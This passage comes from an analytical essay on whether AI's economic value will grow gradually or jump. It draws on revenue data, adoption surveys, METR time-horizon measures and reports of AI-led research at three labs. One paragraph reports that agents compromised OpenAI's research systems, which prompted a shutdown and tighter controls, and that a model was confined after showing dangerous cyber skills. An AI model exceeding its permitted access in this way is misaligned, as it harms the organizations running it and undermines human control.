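The timing does not prove that the model caused the surge. Anthropic credits its growth to demand for Claude, adoption by large companies and new products such as Claude Code and Claude Cowork, and quarterly figures cannot separate the effects of these factors. It is also unclear why growth then slowed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) suggests that demand for Claude Code and other products may be close to saturation. If so, the better model made a new set of tasks worth paying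 for, and customers began using it for them within a few months.

OpenAI's revenue record is patchier. Its annualized revenue was $5.5 billion in December 2024 and $10 billion in June 2025, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI's annualized revenue hits $10 billion* (2025). It reached $25 billion in early 2026 (Muppidi, in *The Math Behind Anthropic’s Mad Revenue Growth*) and nearly $50 billion that September. Over the whole period, revenue multiplied by about 3.5 each year. But if revenue was $29 billion before the 70 percent rise, most of the growth since early 2026 came in a short burst.

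One company's revenue can also surge at a rival's expense, so the combined figures are a better guide to the value of AI as a whole. Combined revenue grew faster each year, but there are too few data points to tell whether its growth sped up gradually.

### Whether organizations set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that the speed of this transformation will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on progress in AI itself. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Having identified this bottleneck, they think the next question is how to make trials faster. An earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology*, predicted that the largest economic effects would take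 decades, because people need time to turn new AI methods into applications and then more time to adopt them.

The surveys fit this view well. AI use has spread widely and individuals report benefits, but profits, pay and hours have barely changed. Managers also expect change sooner than it comes. In 2025, 32 percent of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their organization's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14 percent reported that it had. Now 39 percent expect a reduction in the coming year.

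But weak results could also mean that the AI was not good enough, and none of these surveys shows whether the organization was slow or the tool inadequate. Kapoor and colleagues themselves describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. If AI still lacks the skills for open-ended work, part of the delay comes from the technology, and a better model could end that part without any change in how companies are run.

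Anthropic's sales are the best evidence against the view that AI's value arrives only as fast as organizations change. Customers' procedures, budgets and managers cannot have changed much between the end of 2025 and summer 2026, but their spending rose more than fivefold. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents also said their organization had chosen not to buy some software because it could build its own with coding agents. Software companies and other early users can evidently change quickly when a tool fits work they already do. Most of the economy has not yet had to change quickly, and the surveys are probably a better guide than Anthropic's sales for hospitals, schools or construction firms.

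Even if organizations set the pace, value may not arrive smoothly. The flat 37 percent figure is consistent with gains spreading slowly from company to company, but also with gains building up for a later surge, as in American factories before the 1920s.

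## Whether AI that needs no workaround will arrive first

Firms that spend years reorganizing around today's AI may find that a better AI makes the effort unnecessary. *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), a series of essays by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, uses this possibility to make the strongest case that the value of AI will jump.

Aschenbrenner expected chatbots to develop into a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could join a company like a new employee working from home. It would learn the background from the company's documents and messages, use ordinary software and work on a project for weeks. Weaker models can't do this, so firms have to build special software and procedures around them. He called this tedious work "schlep" and thought it might take longer than developing the remote worker. If so, firms would still be getting little from the weaker models when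 the remote worker arrived, and the gain in economic value could be "somewhat discontinuous".

Suppose AI learns another 20 tasks of the 100-task job every year, and firms need two years to put each improvement to use. The delay alone only postpones each gain by two years. But suppose firms can use the AI that does all 100 tasks as soon as it arrives in year five. At that point they are still using the AI of year three, which does 60 tasks. They go from 60 tasks to 100 at once, and the job goes from about 2.5 times as fast as by hand to 100 times as fast.

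The number of tasks jumps only because the two delays differ. If firms needed six months to introduce the earlier improvements, they would already be using AI for 90 tasks when the remote worker arrived. If the remote worker also took two years to introduce, the number of tasks would keep rising by 20 a year. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore holds only if firms are slow to introduce weak AI and quick to introduce the remote worker.

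### Slow managers or missing skills

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast about AI, argued in June 2025 that large companies were slow to transform their work because it is hard to get humanlike work out of the models, not because managers are too "stodgy", the usual explanation. He had run into this difficulty himself while spending over a hundred hours building small tools to help produce his podcast. The main skill he found missing was continual learning, which means getting better at a job by doing it. A human editor picks up an employer's preferences over months, but a model forgets a correction after the session unless someone writes it down, as programmers do in their instruction files for Claude Code.

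A later essay, reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, adds that companies would adopt AI quickly if it worked like a person, since they hire people all the time and such an AI could read all their messages and documents in minutes. On this view, slow adoption is evidence that AI lacks important skills.

Patel's explanation could make a jump more likely, because one missing skill would be limiting the value of AI in many jobs at once. In June he expected the value of models to jump once they could learn continually. By December he instead expected an early version of that skill within a year and human-level learning only after another five to ten years, so the first company to make progress would not dominate the market. He compared continual learning with models' ability to learn a task from examples in a prompt, which GPT-3 showed in 2020 and which has been improving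 since. If he is right, people will have to write down fewer corrections with each new model, and the value will rise gradually.

Miessler replied in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI* that the limits Patel describes exist only for people who aren't using the tools fully, and that a hundred hours of tinkering was too little. But if an enthusiast needs more than a hundred hours to get good work from AI, most employees will need a long time, so this defense of the models weakens the case that workarounds will arrive quickly.

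Anthropic's sales surged after it released a better model in late 2025, which supports Patel's view, since the managers at its customers had not changed. However, those customers were paying for agents that still needed supervision, so the missing skills limited the agents' value without keeping it near zero.

### Whether workarounds can keep up

The value of AI would jump across much of the economy only if workarounds lagged well behind AI progress, human checks held output down until AI took over the work, and this handover happened in many jobs at about the same time.

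METR's "time horizon" is the usual measure of how fast agents are improving. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defined it as how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with 50% success, and found that it was doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

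The length of tasks that the best agents can do has been doubling every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. If the trend continued, a firm that took two years to redesign its work around an agent would finish when the best agents could do tasks about 100 times as long as when it started. Agents would be able to do tasks that take a person a working month by autumn 2027, and tasks that take a working year about a year after that. Few past reorganizations were fast enough to keep up with that rate of change.

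But long tasks with clear answers are only part of most jobs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Agents also manage much shorter tasks in real work than on METR's tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the length of task they complete 80 percent of the time at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools.

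AI may still be improving at real work at a similar rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on those that would take four to eight hours. In both months, success was about 10 points lower on tasks twice as long. A rise of 22 or 23 points was therefore equivalent to roughly two doublings in task length over seven months, close to METR's rate. Naam finds that task length grows much more slowly at an 80 percent success rate, the level that matters more for work nobody checks.

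People can fill the gaps in an AI's work without a reorganization, which is the reply to Aschenbrenner on speed. A programmer can start correcting an agent's code on the first day, and firms can switch to a better model without starting again. Much of the other preparation also remains useful. Clean records, written procedures, automated tests and rules about access would help an AI remote worker as well as a weaker agent.

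A remote worker might also be slower to introduce than Aschenbrenner assumed, because a more capable agent can do more damage. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that after agents compromised the company's research systems in July, it temporarily shut down a service used for training and restored it with many more restrictions. In August, OpenAI confined its new Astra model to more secure environments after seeing early evidence of dangerous cyber skills. The computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the affected work fell by another 59 percent in a week, and researchers moved most of it to other models. If a company that builds AI needs new controls for its best agents, a bank or hospital will probably not give them full access on the day of release.

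### Human checks and simultaneous handovers

OpenAI's figures also suggest that the human time needed for AI work can fall steeply while people are still involved. Before June 2026, its researchers worked more hours than their agents ran. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. Even if researchers had spent all their time supervising agents, each agent workday would have taken about 2.6 hours of their time, compared with more than eight before June.

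Running time is a poor measure of output, since an agent can spend a day on something useless. More than half of successful tasks of four to eight hours also needed at least one human intervention in the six months before the September report. If a policy keeps these interventions in place, output could still jump when the policy ends, as it could when other human checks are removed. A company that never drops its checks will see its gains level off, and a jump would have to come from a competitor with looser rules.

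Simultaneous handovers are more plausible for AI than they were for telephone exchanges. A model that learned on the job as well as a person does could remove the same obstacle in accounting, law and customer support as soon as it was released.

However, agents do some tasks much better than others, even within one occupation. OpenAI reports success rates of 79 percent for monitoring training runs, 35 percent for launching them and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. If failure were equally likely in each hour of work, a 46 percent success rate on a three-hour task would imply about 21 percent on a six-hour one. The actual rate for tasks of four to eight hours was 35 percent, which suggests that failure depends on the kind of task as well as its length. Jobs with different mixes of tasks should therefore reach the handover at different times.

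Cost will spread the handovers out too. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth each used at least $23,000. At 250 working days a year, the median comes to $600,000, far more than most office workers earn. A firm would not replace an accountant at that price, though OpenAI itself pays less than its customers do and prices tend to fall. Even if AI became able to do many jobs in the same month, some could become worth automating years after others.

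### AI research as a test

AI companies are the best place to look for an early jump in AI's value. Their researchers get the newest models first, know how to use them and can build whatever tools they lack, so workarounds should lag behind new models less there than anywhere else.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the same family of models did the work and judged who led it. A consistent bias in the ratings could make the 26 percent figure too high or too low, but would not easily produce such a steep rise.

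The share of AI-led projects could still rise faster than Claude's contribution to them. If leading means doing most of the work, a project switches from human-led to AI-led when Claude's part grows from 40 to 60 percent. Many similar projects could pass 50 percent within a few months.

METR spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI research at Anthropic had sped up, with access to internal test scores and staff, and reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Scores on Anthropic's index of model capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80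 percent of the speed-up by October 2026, Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. On these figures, AI had raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate.

This supports the reply to the missing-piece argument, because most of the gain came from researchers using AI as an assistant. The index began to rise faster around October 2025, months before Claude led 1 percent of the work. But hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up, and AI may have sustained it later. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up.

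Anthropic staff who used its best internal model reported a much larger effect. On average, they said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. These answers came from informal polls and interviews, and METR's trials have shown that people can badly misjudge such effects. Even if the answers were right, weak links could explain the gap. If 46 percent of the work in a process went 12 times as fast and the rest did not speed up, the whole process would run about 1.7 times as fast.

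If that reading is right, most of the possible gain is still to come and depends on the parts of research that AI has not sped up. METR saw no sign of bottlenecks serious enough to prevent further progress. But OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. It also names computing power as a limit.

#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives a more cautious account. A Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), describes the report's findings on research. AI wrote more than 75 percent of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company found no significant overall speed-up in its research, a conclusion based partly on a survey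 of 12 senior leaders and specialists.

The share of code changes that people delegated entirely to agents grew from 7.5 percent in April to 11.9 percent in September. It will reach half in 2030 if it keeps growing by the same number of percentage points each month, or around the end of 2027 if it keeps growing by the same percentage. We can't tell from two measurements which of these patterns the growth is following.

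Google DeepMind's capability index, which combines 92 tests, rose by 0.118 points per month after April 1, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30 percent faster. The difference was not statistically significant, but the data do not rule out a moderate speed-up. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

In public, Google's leaders emphasized recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. Co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was getting onto that path. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* in late November that this had been a major factor in the quality and pace of its recent models. Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 between October 13 and November 18. Kavukcuoglu did not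 claim that the process ran without people, and he said people would keep oversight of it.

His statement may be consistent with the October report, since the interview came six weeks later and also covered the newer models. AI could also be a major source of progress without raising the pace, if progress would otherwise have slowed as easy improvements ran out. But he gave no measurement of how much AI had contributed, so the October figures are the better evidence.

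#### Three companies, three measures

| Company | AI's part in the work | Effect on the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude led 26% of research and development in August | capability index rising 1.9 times as fast, with most of the increase attributed to AI by METR |
| Google DeepMind | agents handled 11.9% of code changes alone in September | no significant speed-up |
| OpenAI | agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October | no overall figure, though OpenAI believes agents are speeding up research |

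The measures are too different to rank the companies. Agents can write code changes alone, or do most of a project's tasks, while a researcher leads the project. At all three companies, though, AI was doing substantial work while people still chose the direction and corrected mistakes.

AI research is therefore a partial counterexample to Aschenbrenner's argument. Where workarounds are quick, companies seem to benefit before a finished remote worker arrives. Hospitals and insurers have much longer delays, so the test is weaker evidence about them. A remote worker developed in the laboratories could reach them before they had made much use of the earlier agents, which is the situation Aschenbrenner described.

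### From 20 percent to everything in about three years

A gradual path could also leave firms very little time to adapt. In 2023, Tom Davidson forecast that AI would take roughly three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. In his model, each share of tasks requires a certain amount of "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. His best guess was that an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would require about 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do 20 percent.

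Effective compute would have to grow about 22-fold a year to close that gap in three years. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) summarizes Aschenbrenner's estimate that computing power and better algorithms together multiply effective compute by about ten each year. At that rate, the gap would take four years to close. In Davidson's model, it closes sooner because investors spend more as AI becomes more profitable, and because AI increasingly helps to improve chips and algorithms. The share of tasks AI can do rises continuously in the model, without depending on a single missing skill at the end.

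Davidson counted a task only if firms could profitably have AI do it after less than a year of engineering and rearranging their work. His three years therefore measure progress in what AI could readily do, and actual use could lag behind. In the example with 20 new tasks a year, a two-year delay left firms 40 tasks behind. If AI went from 20 tasks to 100 in three years, the same delay would leave them more than 50 behind, and an AI remote worker that firms could use without rearranging their work would cause a larger jump. So even if AI improves quickly and smoothly, its value can rise less smoothly.

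Later work has mostly modeled AI research instead of the whole economy. In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how fast AI would progress once it had fully automated the improvement of AI software, with no increase in computing power. They put the chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year at about 60 percent, and the chance of more than ten years of progress in that time at about 20 percent. In 2026 a METR researcher published a model of when AI would do nearly all AI research and development. METR (2026) describes it as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, another forecast of AI automating AI research. These models answer a different question from Davidson's three-year estimate, so they don't replace it. But they make his result depend less on firms in general, since AI companies could make most of the advance by themselves.

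Claude's rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is compatible with Davidson's forecast of a fast path but does little to test it. Davidson's measure is what AI can do across all cognitive work, while Anthropic's covers what Claude leads, under supervision, at one company that is unusually good at using it.

### How much company figures can settle

AI companies have reasons to report both high and low estimates of how much AI speeds up their research. Fast progress impresses investors and recruits. But some companies have promised stronger precautions once the speedup is large enough, so a low estimate may make a safety report look better. Anthropic's threshold is AI doubling the pace of progress, and in August it said its models had not reached it. METR's best guess is a speedup of about 1.7 times, but the uncertainty extends well above 2.

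Outside checks help only if readers can see the evidence. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on the 80 percent figure. METR (2026) had earlier found that a staff survey Anthropic relied on in its February risk report was small and poorly framed, and provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic now plans to embed evaluators from several organizations and have them check its measurements.

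Ratings can mislead even when people give them honestly. A reader objects in a comment on Redwood Research's blog that the share of work done by AI doesn't account for changes in which work people choose to do, like those that spoiled METR's second trial with programmers. If a team uses agents to run ten experiments for each one it used to run by hand, AI's share of the work will rise sharply even if nine of the ten are useless. Capability scores avoid this problem, but spending, hiring and luck also affect them.

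The figures are good enough to show that AI laboratories get useful work from agents that still need people. But none of the three companies has tried to do its research without people, so the figures can't show how much more the laboratories would gain if the agents didn't need them. The most informative figure would be the human time spent per successful research result, measured the same way every few months by someone outside the company.
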